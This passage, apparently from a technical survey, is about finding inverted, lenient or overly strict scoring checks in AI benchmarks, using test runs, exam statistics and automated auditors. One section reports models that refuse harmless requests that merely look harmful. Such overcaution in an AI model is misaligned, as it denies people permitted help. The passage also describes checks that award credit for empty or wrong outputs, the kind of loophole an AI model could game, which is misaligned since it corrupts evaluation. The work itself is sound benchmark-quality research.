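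Rerunning an old solution on a rewritten task can miss problems that human reviewers catch. *No More, No Less* describes how the TAB researchers tested their rewrites of the Terminal-Bench tasks. They ran each original solution in the original environment and in a version of the task that contained the hidden details but no distractor. They also ran a script that carried out both the original solution and the distractor's irrelevant request, to confirm that obeying the request didn't break the task. All 89 tasks passed, but human reviewers then sent most of them back for revision.

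The two results are compatible because a stored solution is a fixed script that doesn't use the instruction, so it passes the old check however badly someone has rewritten the instruction. If a rewrite changed "keep the newest" to "delete the newest", the old solution would still pass, and that pass would be evidence that the check contradicts the instruction. After a rewrite, somebody has to write a new solution from the new instruction.

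*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, decides which verdict each submission should get before running the check. Task authors label alternative and defective submissions according to the task's requirements, and a second person reviews the labels without relying on the check's output. When a label differs from the check's verdict, the team reviews the task's specification. In the published results, the checks accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and all 85 alternatives, and rejected all 21 empty submissions. The reference solutions reached that pass rate only after review and repair, so it doesn't show how many faults the procedure caught.

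A second reference solution also helps if its author works independently. *DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to install and run research software, tested each of its 51 checks on an independently built deployment, and all 51 passed.

None of these runs can reveal that an instruction misrepresents its source, as in the earlier example of the misread recording, because runs derived from that instruction would still get the expected verdicts. If a task has a source, at least one expected verdict should come directly from the source.

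### Testing one condition at a time

Four runs can also miss a check that is inverted only for certain outcomes. In the METR tasks that failed agents for stopping at the stated score, a reference solution well above that score would pass and runs well below it would fail, as they should. Only a run that landed exactly on the stated score would reveal the error.

It therefore helps to write pairs of runs that differ in only one condition. Xiao and Cai's replies to the budget task were such runs, with the right totals but reversed verdicts. For a numerical limit, the useful runs have values just below, exactly at and just above the limit.

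*CoworkerBench* applies this idea across a whole benchmark. Each of its 100 tasks has a reference workday that must pass every check. The tasks also come with 690 deliberate wrong paths, each of which must fail exactly the checks listed for it. In the television task, the reference run tells the advertiser that the show is off and that the sales manager will call. The wrong path fails because it promises a replacement the following Thursday at 9:30.

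Requiring a named check to fail is stricter than requiring the whole run to fail, because a bad run can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file. Such a failure gives no evidence about the condition that the developers wanted to test. The wrong paths made 92.8% of the checks fail at least once. No deliberate mistake has confirmed that the other 41 or so can fail.

Few benchmarks seem to include wrong runs that must fail. *CoworkerBench* compares itself with 16 other benchmarks. It found reference runs, at least in part, in nine of them, but wrong runs that must fail in only two, Terminal-Bench and Gaia2.

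Developers can also test whether their runs would reveal an inversion. *VerifierBench* changes one condition in a working check and requires at least one test case to get a different verdict. In the sound backup check, changing "Thursday's file is present" to "Thursday's file is absent" makes the reference solution fail, so the four runs test that condition. If reversing a condition left every verdict the same, the developers would need another run.

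### Credit for empty and corrupted files

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, tested the checks on 240 office tasks by submitting three things for each task: the reference solution, an empty folder, and files with the right names but meaningless contents. Scores are graded, so the expected results were 1, 0 and 0. The researchers also had people score 60 agent outputs of each type and compared those scores with the automatic ones on a 100-point scale.

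| Type of task (60 of each) | Reference scored 1 | Empty output scored 0 | Corrupted output scored 0 | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 60 | 60 | 60 | 9.6 points |
| Documents | 60 | 53 | 53 | 8.5 points |
| Spreadsheets | 60 | 27 | 26 | 3.8 points |
| Several file types | 60 | 60 | 60 | 7.4 points |

Of the 720 runs, 639 got the expected score. Seven document tasks gave credit to both empty and corrupted outputs. Six of these awarded 0.10 because the input files were unchanged, and the seventh awarded 0.25 for unchanged inputs and for having no placeholder text, which an empty folder can't contain. Among the spreadsheet tasks, 15 gave between 0.05 and 0.20 for an empty output and 16 did so for a corrupted one. Another 18 gave negative scores in both cases because of existing penalties.

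These are small amounts of unearned credit, and every reference solution scored far above the invalid outputs. A complete inversion is therefore unlikely, unless a reference solution makes the same mistake as its check. But none of the 720 runs did a task backwards, so we can't tell from them whether, for example, a table sorted in the wrong order would outscore a correctly sorted one. In a smaller test of a more plausible error, the researchers replaced the formulas in seven spreadsheet tasks with fixed numbers, which look right but don't update. Scores fell only to between 0.75 and 0.79.

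The human scores are another reason for caution. The presentation checks handled every empty and corrupted file correctly but differed most from the human raters, while the spreadsheet checks mishandled more than half of the invalid files but differed least. Rejecting invalid files and judging real work are evidently separate abilities, and Liu and colleagues conclude that neither test can replace the other.

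### Checking that better work scores higher

Some tasks have no pass mark, only a score to improve. When the check for such a task is inverted, the error is usually a wrong sign. For example, the task may ask for the lowest cost while the check awards more points for a higher one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, tested for inverted checks on 18 problems from competitions and research. They reran known solutions and compared the results with the published scores. For classification and similar tasks, they also submitted trivial answers, such as the same label for every item, and verified that the strong solutions scored higher. This comparison tests directly for inversion and needs only two solutions, one clearly better than the other. They repaired the checks that failed and dropped tasks whose checks they couldn't fix.

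Comparing an excellent solution with a trivial one is a coarse test, since a check could pass it and still score the worse of two good solutions higher. Zhang and colleagues used a finer test on three tasks from ROADEF, a series of optimisation contests. The contests had scored entries by rank, and the researchers converted the results to an absolute scale. They compared the new scores with the original order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. The correlations were between 0.96 and 0.98, so the conversion hadn't reversed the scale.

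### Predicting a disagreement and staging it

Song and colleagues automated a more targeted search, called SimAudit, across 142 simulated robot tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. For each task, a language model predicts where the check will be wrong, then creates that situation in the simulator.

Using only the instruction, the model first writes what must be true of the scene when the task is done. Then, using only the code, it writes what the check accepts. Keeping the descriptions separate serves the same purpose as having human reviewers read the instruction before the check. In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

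The model uses such differences to make at most four predictions per task. Each describes a state, the verdict the check will give, the opposite verdict a person would give, and the line of code responsible. One prediction for the stand was that the check would pass while the robot still held the object in the air.

Next, the model writes a short program that creates the state, using the benchmark's own robot movements where possible, and runs the original check. In this case, the robot picked up a computer mouse, held it above the stand and sent the command to open the gripper. The check passed one simulation step later, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

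Finally, a second model reviews images of the scene from several cameras. It sees the instruction and the check's verdicts but never the code, so the check's logic can't influence how it interprets the task. It rejects any state that the images don't support or that could arise only if the simulator moved an object in a physically impossible way.

The model made 568 proposals, four per task. The check gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them, and the reviewer rejected about two-thirds of those. It rejected 37 of the 91 proposals it reviewed from RoboTwin 2.0 as physically unrealistic, and another 19 because the images contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success. Removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks.

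| Benchmark | Tasks with a defect | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 49 | 40 | 21 |

Two people examined and confirmed all 61 defects. They also found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected cases. SimAudit's reports therefore seem very reliable, but nobody has counted the faults that the model failed to predict. An audit takes 18 minutes and costs 78 cents per task on average, or about $110 for all 142 tasks.

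### Repairing the checks and rescoring the robots

Song and colleagues repaired the checks by replacing indirect signals with physical measurements, so a repaired check tests whether the gripper's fingers still press on the object. They added conditions that the instruction required and removed those it didn't mention. They also required success to last one second, because one original check had passed a stack of three blocks that began to fall within 60 milliseconds.

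A repair can make a check too strict or leave the old fault in place. To rule out the first problem, the researchers reran the scripted demonstrations, and the repaired checks accepted all 1,233. To catch the second, they kept the states that had exposed the 61 defects as a regression suite, a set of cases to rerun after every change.

They then scored the same robot runs with both versions. The verdicts differed in up to 9.1% of a control model's runs, with the maximum for VPP, whose score on RoboDojo rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. But the RoboDojo test used only the 11 tasks with known defects, in ten layouts each, so 9.1% is 10 runs out of 110. Across all 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed. The models ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks.

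The effects on single tasks were much larger. In one, the robot has to press a bell, but the original check passed if the gripper stopped just above it. With the repaired check, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and none of π0.5's successes still counted, while all of LingBot-VA's did. In another task, the original check required a stapler to be placed on its mat at an angle that isn't in the instruction. Evo-1 was a few degrees off and had no successes. With the repaired check, it succeeded in most runs.

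### Were any of the defects inversions?

None of the 61 is a clear inversion. Full inversion is almost impossible in RoboTwin 2.0, because the benchmark keeps a test layout only if the scripted demonstration passes the check. A check that failed every correct attempt would leave the task with no layouts.

A partial inversion would need a false pass and a false failure on the same point of the same task. RoboTwin 2.0 has 31 defects in 25 tasks, so at most six tasks have more than one. RoboCasa365 has only one false failure, so at most one of its tasks can have both kinds of defect. RoboDojo has 12 defects in 11 tasks, so the limit there is also one. In total, at most about eight of the 142 tasks can have known defects in both directions, and those defects may concern unrelated points.

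The closest candidate is RoboTwin 2.0's check for whether a robot has let go of an object. It reads the last command sent to the gripper and counts any value above 0.8 as open. A robot that sends the full open command therefore passes while its fingers are still closed, and one that has put a cup on its coaster and moved away fails if its last command was 0.7. Counting only these two kinds of run, the check passes every robot still holding the object and fails every robot that has released it, so J is −1.

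That is a mild local inversion by the definition used here. Song and colleagues continued ten test runs that had passed with the object still in the gripper, and all ten ended with the object in the right place. The false passes mostly gave credit a moment before the robot would have earned it by finishing the task. The false failures are more serious, because a control model that consistently stops short of the full command can do the task correctly every time and never pass.

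## Can the pattern of models' scores reveal an inverted check?

Somebody has to write test runs separately for every task. A method that takes less work uses only a table of which models passed which tasks, which a benchmark already has. Exam designers have long used similar tables of students' results to find questions with a wrong answer key. On a sound question, students who do well on the rest of the exam are more likely to be marked right than weaker students. If the key is reversed, they are more likely to be marked wrong.

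### Correlating one task with all the others

The simplest measure is the item-rest correlation ("item" is the exam designers' word for a question or task). For each model, we take its result on one task, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its average score on all the other tasks. We then calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two across all models. Suppose six models have these results:

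| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the other tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Result on this task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows have averages of 0.6 and 0.5. If we multiply each model's two deviations from these averages and add the products, we get −0.6. The squared deviations add up to 0.28 for the scores and 1.5 for the results, so

r = −0.6 / √(0.28 × 1.5) ≈ −0.93.

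We leave the task out of the average because every task correlates perfectly with itself, which could hide a reversal in a short benchmark.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates this correlation for 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using results from 66 models. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

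This correlation tends to have the same sign as J. A model that reaches the goal in a share p of its runs passes at rate b + J × p. Across models, the covariance between this pass rate and p is J times the variance of p, so it is negative when J is negative. This assumes that the check errs at the same rates for every model, and that models with a higher p also do better on the other tasks.

For a check that fails every good run, a is 1 and J is −b, so the correlation is strongly negative only if bad runs often pass. If a two-option question has the wrong key, every wrong answer passes and b is 1. If the answer can be any number, wrong answers rarely match the faulty key, so b and the correlation are both close to 0. The method should therefore work best on questions with few possible answers.

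### Why sound tasks should correlate positively

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, work out when we should expect positive correlations. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the results can tell us about the model's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard model from exam theory:

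P(model i passes task j) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ).

Here, θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model has a single ability, and a higher ability improves its chances on every task.

The argument also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, passing one task doesn't make passing another more or less likely. Any covariance between two tasks then comes from differences in ability between models. The chance of passing each task rises with ability, and two quantities that rise with the same variable can't have a negative covariance. Any two sound tasks should therefore have a correlation of zero or more, and each should correlate positively with the total score. A task with an inverted check breaks this pattern because stronger models are less likely to pass it.

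Truong and colleagues use three statistics to find tasks that break the pattern:

- The average tetrachoric correlation compares a task with each of the others. It treats every pass or fail as the result of a hidden continuous quantity crossing a threshold, and estimates how those quantities correlate.
- The scalability coefficient adds up a task's covariances with all the others and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.
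- The item-total correlation is the item-rest correlation with the task left in the total.

They applied the method to nine benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medicine, Thai exam questions and AI safety, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then reviewed the 50 questions in each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where the method was most precise, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. Precision was lower on the others, but the method can still save reviewers a lot of work. For comparison, an earlier review of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had labelled 88 of 997 questions (9%) as faulty.

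The 84% includes faults of every kind, such as ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors, and many of these are not inversions. In one GSM8K question, the check failed "$7.00" and passed "$7". That check is too strict rather than inverted, but it could still produce a negative correlation if stronger models write the cents more often.

### Comparing tasks in pairs

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) propose a statistic called the signed isotonic R² in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. For each pair of tasks, they find the non-decreasing function of the first task's results that best predicts the second task's results. They calculate R², the share of variance the function explains, and make it positive if the two sets of results tend to rise together and negative if not. A task's value is the average over all its pairs, and reviewers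 start with the tasks that have the lowest values.

For pass-or-fail tasks that correlate positively, this R² is the squared correlation. If the correlation is negative, the best non-decreasing function is a flat line, which explains none of the variance, so the published formula gives 0 rather than a negative number. Hardy and colleagues describe reversed questions as having negative or unusually small values, and either would put them near the top of the review queue.

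They tested the statistic on three AI benchmarks with known faulty questions. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with each other task | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
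| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |

The new statistic is clearly better than the item-rest correlation only on high-school mathematics. On the other two benchmarks, all four methods are within 0.01 of each other. Hardy and colleagues also drew repeated samples of 50 models and 200 questions, and the signed isotonic R² had the best average rank among dozens of statistics.

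These results may overstate how well all four methods work. Some of the labels came from Truong and colleagues, whose experts reviewed questions that a tetrachoric correlation had already flagged. A faulty question with a normal correlation could have gone unreviewed and counted as sound.

### Rising and falling curves

Item response theory is the branch of exam statistics that includes the Rasch model. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more flexible version to look directly for reversed questions. It gives the probability of a pass as

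P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

In this formula, a is the steepness of the curve and b is the difficulty of the question, not the error rates they stand for elsewhere. The weakest models pass at rate c and the strongest at rate d.

Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each question. With d set to 1, the pass rate rises towards 100% as ability increases. With d set to 0, it falls towards zero. They then compared how well the curves fit, using the average log-likelihood per model:

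Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

A positive value means the falling curve fits better. In the six-model example, a steep falling curve fits almost perfectly, so its log-likelihood is close to 0. The rising curve fits best when it is flat at one half, which gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so Δℓ is about 0.69.

The audit covered 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and 114 models. Most of the questions ask which of two replies to a user is better, so a wrong key fully inverts them. In one question, the task was to write a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The key marks a program that returns only one count as better than a program that returns both. Δℓ for this question is 0.385.

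Δℓ was positive for 874 questions. A judge based on GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these as either wrongly labelled or too subjective for a single key, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 questions with the highest Δℓ, 95% had wrong labels, excluding the subjective ones. Δℓ and the item-rest correlation both had 98% precision on their first 100 flags, but the correlation's precision fell to 88% on its first 200.

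The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the 114 models, so it wasn't independent of the data. Removing its scores barely changed the ranking, and Land and Bikel reviewed the questions with the highest values by hand. But if all strong models make the same mistake, both the statistic and the judge could still flag a correct key as wrong.

### How many models are enough?

With few models, many sound tasks have negative correlations by chance. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 tasks, 10 of them inverted, and that sound tasks have a true correlation of 0.3. With ten models, about a fifth of the sound tasks would have negative correlations, by a standard approximation. Even if flagging negative correlations caught all 10 inverted tasks, it would also flag about 100 sound ones, for a precision of 9%. With 50 models, it would flag about 8 sound tasks, for a precision of roughly 55%.

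Land and Bikel measured this effect by repeating their audit with fewer models. They also tried a simpler method, which ranks questions by how often the ten strongest available models fail them.

| Number of models | Precision of Δℓ, first 100 flags | Precision of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

Even seven models gave useful results here, probably because they covered a wide range of ability and most questions had only two options. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from the same developer often make the same mistakes.

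Few agent benchmarks have that many results, though SWE-bench Verified does. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) collected 168 public runs of it and kept 166. But 39 of those use the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, so they aren't fully independent test takers. A leaderboard run also usually records only one result per task, so an agent that would pass a task half the time is recorded as either passing or failing it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 calls for five attempts at each task, which gives a better estimate of each agent's pass rate.

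More attempts can't fully make up for having few models. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ordered six models by strength, collected 20 answers from each to every question, and flagged questions where stronger models did worse by more than chance would explain. Depending on the benchmark, 90% to 98% of their decisions stayed the same when they used only 15 answers per model, and 66% to 95% stayed the same when they used only three models.

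The results also need to be correct. Bulut could compare reported scores with task-by-task files for 41 SWE-bench runs, and in two of them the file contradicted the score. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Adding a seventh model that fails every task to the worked example changes the correlation from −0.93 to −0.34, because the false record pairs a low overall score with failure on this task.

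### Tasks that every model fails

If every model fails a task, the task's results have no variance and the correlation is undefined (0/0). Bulut found 27 such tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Some may be very hard or impossible. Others may have a check that is too strict, or an inverted check that rewards a mistake no agent makes, as in the backup task with cautious agents.

Land and Bikel's data also contained 27 questions that every generative model failed, which they had to leave out of their statistic. They read these questions and judged 22 to be wrongly labelled and 5 to be subjective. Most had only two options, so a model that guessed would be right half the time, and difficulty alone couldn't explain why more than a hundred models all failed. On an agent task, guessing almost never succeeds, so unanimous failure is much weaker evidence of a fault.

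### Inversions that sort models by habit

Some inverted checks penalise models for following instructions rather than for their ability, like those in the METR tasks that failed agents for stopping at the stated score. Suppose three of the six models in the worked example stop at the target and fail, while the other three go past it and pass. If the three that stop have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the correlation is −0.31. If they have scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the correlation is +0.31 and the task looks sound, even though the check is just as wrong.

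Correlating models' scores on such a task with their scores on other instruction-following tests, instead of the whole benchmark, would help because obedient models should do well on those tests. But someone has to suspect the problem first.

Memorisation can hide an inversion in a similar way. If a strong model was trained on a faulty key, it may pass the task and raise the correlation. Land and Bikel found a possible case in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' replies. Its judgements matched 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They couldn't tell whether it had been trained on those benchmarks or had acquired the same biases elsewhere.

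### When the other tasks are wrong too

The item-rest correlation measures a model's strength by its score on the rest of the benchmark. A few inverted tasks barely change that score, but widespread faults can make a strong model look weak, which undermines the comparison. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the faulty questions were revised and second from the top afterwards.

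Land and Bikel reduced this problem by estimating ability only from questions with an item-rest correlation above 0.2, then testing all questions against that estimate. But if more than half of a benchmark's tasks were inverted in the same way, the inverted tasks would correlate positively with the total score and the sound ones would look inverted. An error in shared code, like the one in LIBERO-PRO, could have this effect within a group of tasks, so it is safer to measure ability with tasks from outside the group.

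### Sound tasks that look reversed

A sound task can also produce a negative correlation. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of the 165 questions it tested from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They assumed the answer keys were correct because experts had validated them. On the flagged questions, weaker models seemed to guess at random, while stronger models chose the same plausible wrong answer. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the weaker models scored higher.

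Other sound tasks look reversed because they measure a different ability from the rest of the benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and found that a single ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks tended to do worse on a third, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If someone combined these questions into one benchmark consisting mostly of harmful requests, many of the sound questions that use harmless requests would probably have negative item-rest correlations.

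Weaker models can also do better on safety tasks because they don't understand the request or can't carry it out. AIR-Bench, one of the nine benchmarks that Truong and colleagues studied, includes a request in Australian slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and did better than models that understood the request. The check may have judged the stories correctly, but the task rewarded models for misunderstanding the request. Llama-3.2-11B's low Completion rate on BLIND-ACT is a similar case.

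Which tasks look reversed depends partly on which models are tested. Hu and colleagues flagged 3.8% of GSM8K questions when they used six models from the Qwen2.5 family, and 28.1% when they used six models from several families. A mixed group may reveal more real faults, but differences in the models' strengths can also make sound questions look reversed. Hardy and colleagues recommend analysing each topic separately when a benchmark covers several abilities.

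### From a flag to a cause

A negative value is a reason to review a task, but it doesn't identify what is wrong. Land and Bikel describe their flags as "a review queue and not a relabeling". *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for building tests for robots and similar agents, follows the same principle. It fits an item response model to the results of 11 models and labels tasks with a negative slope "ReverseRisk". These tasks still count toward the benchmark score as before while they are reviewed for a wrong answer, a scoring error, an ambiguity or a mismatch with the scene.

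For an agent task, a good first step is to compare two transcripts, one from a strong model that failed and one from a weak model that passed. If the strong model did what the instruction asked and the weak one did the opposite, the check is inverted, at least for those outcomes. If both met the goal but wrote the answer in different formats, the check is too strict. If the strong model made a real mistake that the weak one avoided, the check may be sound.

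## How well do automated auditors find disagreements between task and check?

A language model can compare a task's instruction with its check and report disagreements for about ten cents per task. When researchers tested general-purpose auditors on faults that people had found independently, single models found between a third and two-thirds. None of these figures is for inverted checks alone. Some inversions should be among the easiest faults for a model to notice, but others are barely visible in the files it reads.

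### How an auditor reads a task

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe an auditor called BenchGuard. For each task, it puts the instruction, the reference program, the check and a description of the environment into a single prompt. The prompt takes the model through six steps:

1. Read the instruction and work out what the output should be.
2. Trace the reference program line by line and compare it with the instruction.
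3. Trace the check and ask whether it tests what the instruction requests.
4. Look for requirements that the instruction leaves out, ignoring details that an agent could find by opening a file, such as column names.
5. Look for faults in the environment, such as missing software.
6. Merge reports that a single fix would resolve, split those that need separate fixes, and write the final list.

Each BenchGuard report cites the lines of code behind it and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard discards reports below 0.3 and reserves the highest confidence band for cases where a specific line contradicts a specific statement. The inverted backup check would be such a case.

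BenchGuard found a real contradiction like this in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. One instruction asks for a list of drugs with one SMILES string per line (SMILES is a notation for the structure of molecules), but the check looks for drug names, such as "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instruction fails, while one that writes names can pass, so the check reverses the format requirement. Several rounds of human review had missed this.

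If agents have already attempted a task, BenchGuard can add one of their programs to the prompt, with a warning not to assume that the agent is right. The program shows how the agent understood the instruction. With this evidence, all five models that Tu and colleagues tested identified the SMILES fault.

### BenchGuard's recall, precision and cost

With Claude Opus 4.6, BenchGuard found 10 of the 12 known faults in ScienceAgentBench (83.3%) from the task files alone, and 11 (91.7%) when it also had agents' programs. The other four models found 7 each without the programs and between 7 and 10 with them.

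These figures probably overstate recall, because the list of 12 faults came from the audit itself. BenchGuard's models found the faults and the benchmark's authors then confirmed them, so the list can't include a fault that every model missed.

A test on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is more informative. Experts had independently revised 17 of its tasks, and Tu and colleagues broke those revisions down into 24 separate faults. Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 24 (54.2%), and the other models found between 8 and 12. The five models together found 20 (also 83.3%), but at least three of them agreed on only 11. Extra evidence did not reliably help on this benchmark. When the researchers added summaries of agents' runs, Opus's recall fell to 33.3%, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's rose from 45.8% to 66.7%.

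BenchGuard's precision is unknown. On ScienceAgentBench, 58.1% of Opus's reports at least partly matched a known fault, and 67.6% did with agents' programs. But these figures cover only reports on the 12 tasks with known faults, so they leave out any false alarms on the other 90. A report that matches no known fault may still be correct. On BIXBench, 272 reports matched nothing on the experts' list. Tu and colleagues reviewed all of them in under an hour and judged that 24, on five tasks, were strong candidates for faults the experts had missed.

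Three of those five tasks show how little a report's wording reveals about whether a check is inverted:

- One report describes an "inverted" numerical range. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no number lies in the range, so the check fails every answer and is not inverted in the sense used here.
- In another task, the scorer removes a minus sign. If it does so for both the answer and the reference, it accepts answers with the wrong sign, which makes it too lenient.
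- A third question asks about the jackdaw, but the stored answer seems to be for the zebra finch. If so, the check is inverted, because the right answer fails and the answer for the wrong bird passes.

Auditing all 102 ScienceAgentBench tasks with Opus cost $9.50, or $10.94 with agents' programs included. Running all five models on the 50 BIXBench tasks cost $14.38. At these prices, people's time is likely to be the main expense.

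### An auditor that can open files

BenchGuard's standard version can assess only what is in its prompt. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses an agent with a command line that can follow references from one file to another. The researchers ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged 25.7% as having a major fault. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

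The auditor's recall was measured by comparing its reports with faults that other people had already fixed, and its precision by having experts review samples of its flags.

| Test of Auto Benchmark Audit | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed | 21 | found 14 (66.7%) |
| Faults that experts fixed in BIXBench | 24 | found 15 (62.5%) |
| Major flags from 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% correct |
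| Minor flags from the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% correct |
| Major flags on SWE-bench Verified, using agents' transcripts | 25 | 92% correct |

The Terminal-Bench result is the strongest evidence of recall, because the maintainers chose what to fix without seeing the audit. The precision figures count only flags that the reviewers fully confirmed, and including partly correct flags raises them to 91%, 83% and 96%. But the reviewed flags came from a few prominent benchmarks, so these rates may not hold for the medical and safety benchmarks, where the auditor flagged the most tasks. The 25.7% flag rate is therefore not an estimate of how many tasks are faulty.

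The researchers audited eight benchmarks with and without agents' transcripts. On average, the audits without transcripts caught only 53% of the major faults reported in the audits that used them. Studying the runs evidently reveals different problems from reading the files, as it did when Dan and colleagues reviewed SWE-Bench Pro.

When Wang and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These are almost certainly percentage points rather than relative changes, because the paper reports the comparable rise on DABstep, another benchmark, as 12.8 percentage points.

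Higher scores don't prove that the removed tasks were faulty, since removing the hardest tasks would also raise the average. If we remove a share f of the tasks, the average rises by

f × (pass rate on the remaining tasks − pass rate on the removed tasks).

If f were a quarter, a rise of 9.9 points would mean that agents' pass rate was about 40 points lower on the removed tasks than on the rest. The gap could exist because the checks are inverted or too strict, or because the tasks are difficult.

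Other auditors combine a model with fixed rules. COBA, the auditor in *AgentSuite* (2026), looks for mismatches between four parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA's results closely match those of expert reviewers. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, also used automated checks and a model judge to find faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Comparing a task's parts should catch a reversal like the one in WAH-NL's apple and wine task, but it can't determine which part is wrong.

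### Running a counterexample

A model can describe a fault convincingly and still be wrong about what the code does. *Veritas* therefore counts a fault as confirmed only if a counterexample gets the predicted score from the real check, much as SimAudit does for robot tasks. *Veritas* is mainly about generating new checks, but it also audits the existing checks for 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam.

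One model read each check and looked for the boundaries between passing and failing. For each boundary, it wrote a wrong answer that was almost right and a correct answer that differed from the reference. It also reported 723 suspected faults, eight of which cited code that didn't exist.

A second model then tried to refute each report, using only the report and the source code. It could object, for example, that the first model had misread the code, that another part of the check would catch the wrong answer first, or that the behaviour was intended. Any doubt counted as a refutation, and only 158 reports remained.

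The paper counts 565 rejected reports, which seems to include the eight with false citations. The second model rejected 83% of them because the behaviour was intended or the report exaggerated its severity, and only 4% because of misread code or invented numbers. So the first model mostly described the code correctly but was too quick to call its behaviour a fault. The large number of rejections also reflects the rule that any doubt was enough to reject a report.

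The researchers tested 70 of the surviving reports with counterexamples. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, so 95% of the conclusive runs supported the report. One counterexample failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment. Of the 82 tasks, 27 had a confirmed fault. One check compares only five totals, so it gives full marks to an answer that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer".

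This procedure is good at avoiding false alarms, but it could miss inverted checks. For example, the second model may reject a correct report because the reversal looks intended. A line requiring Thursday's backup to be gone looks deliberate to anyone who sees only the code, and *Veritas* doesn't list the task's instruction among the second model's inputs.

The other problem is that *Veritas* requires the reference solution to get full marks. A fully inverted check fails a correct reference solution, so *Veritas* would treat the result as inconclusive or attribute the failure to the environment. In tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Veritas* excluded 22 of 66 tasks because the reference solution failed. Most of these failures probably come from the environment, but only an opposite run would reveal any inverted checks among them.

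### Asking about one kind of fault

A narrower question can produce more accurate flags. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked only for coding tests that are too strict. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a competent developer who had read only the instruction could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. They flagged a task only if both models answered yes.

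The researchers took their test cases from earlier human audits and agents' results. Together, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude flagged 100 of 112 tasks known to be too strict (89%) and 4 of 94 believed to be sound (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks, while Claude alone did as well as the pair. These rates may be worse on borderline tasks, since the test cases were clear ones.

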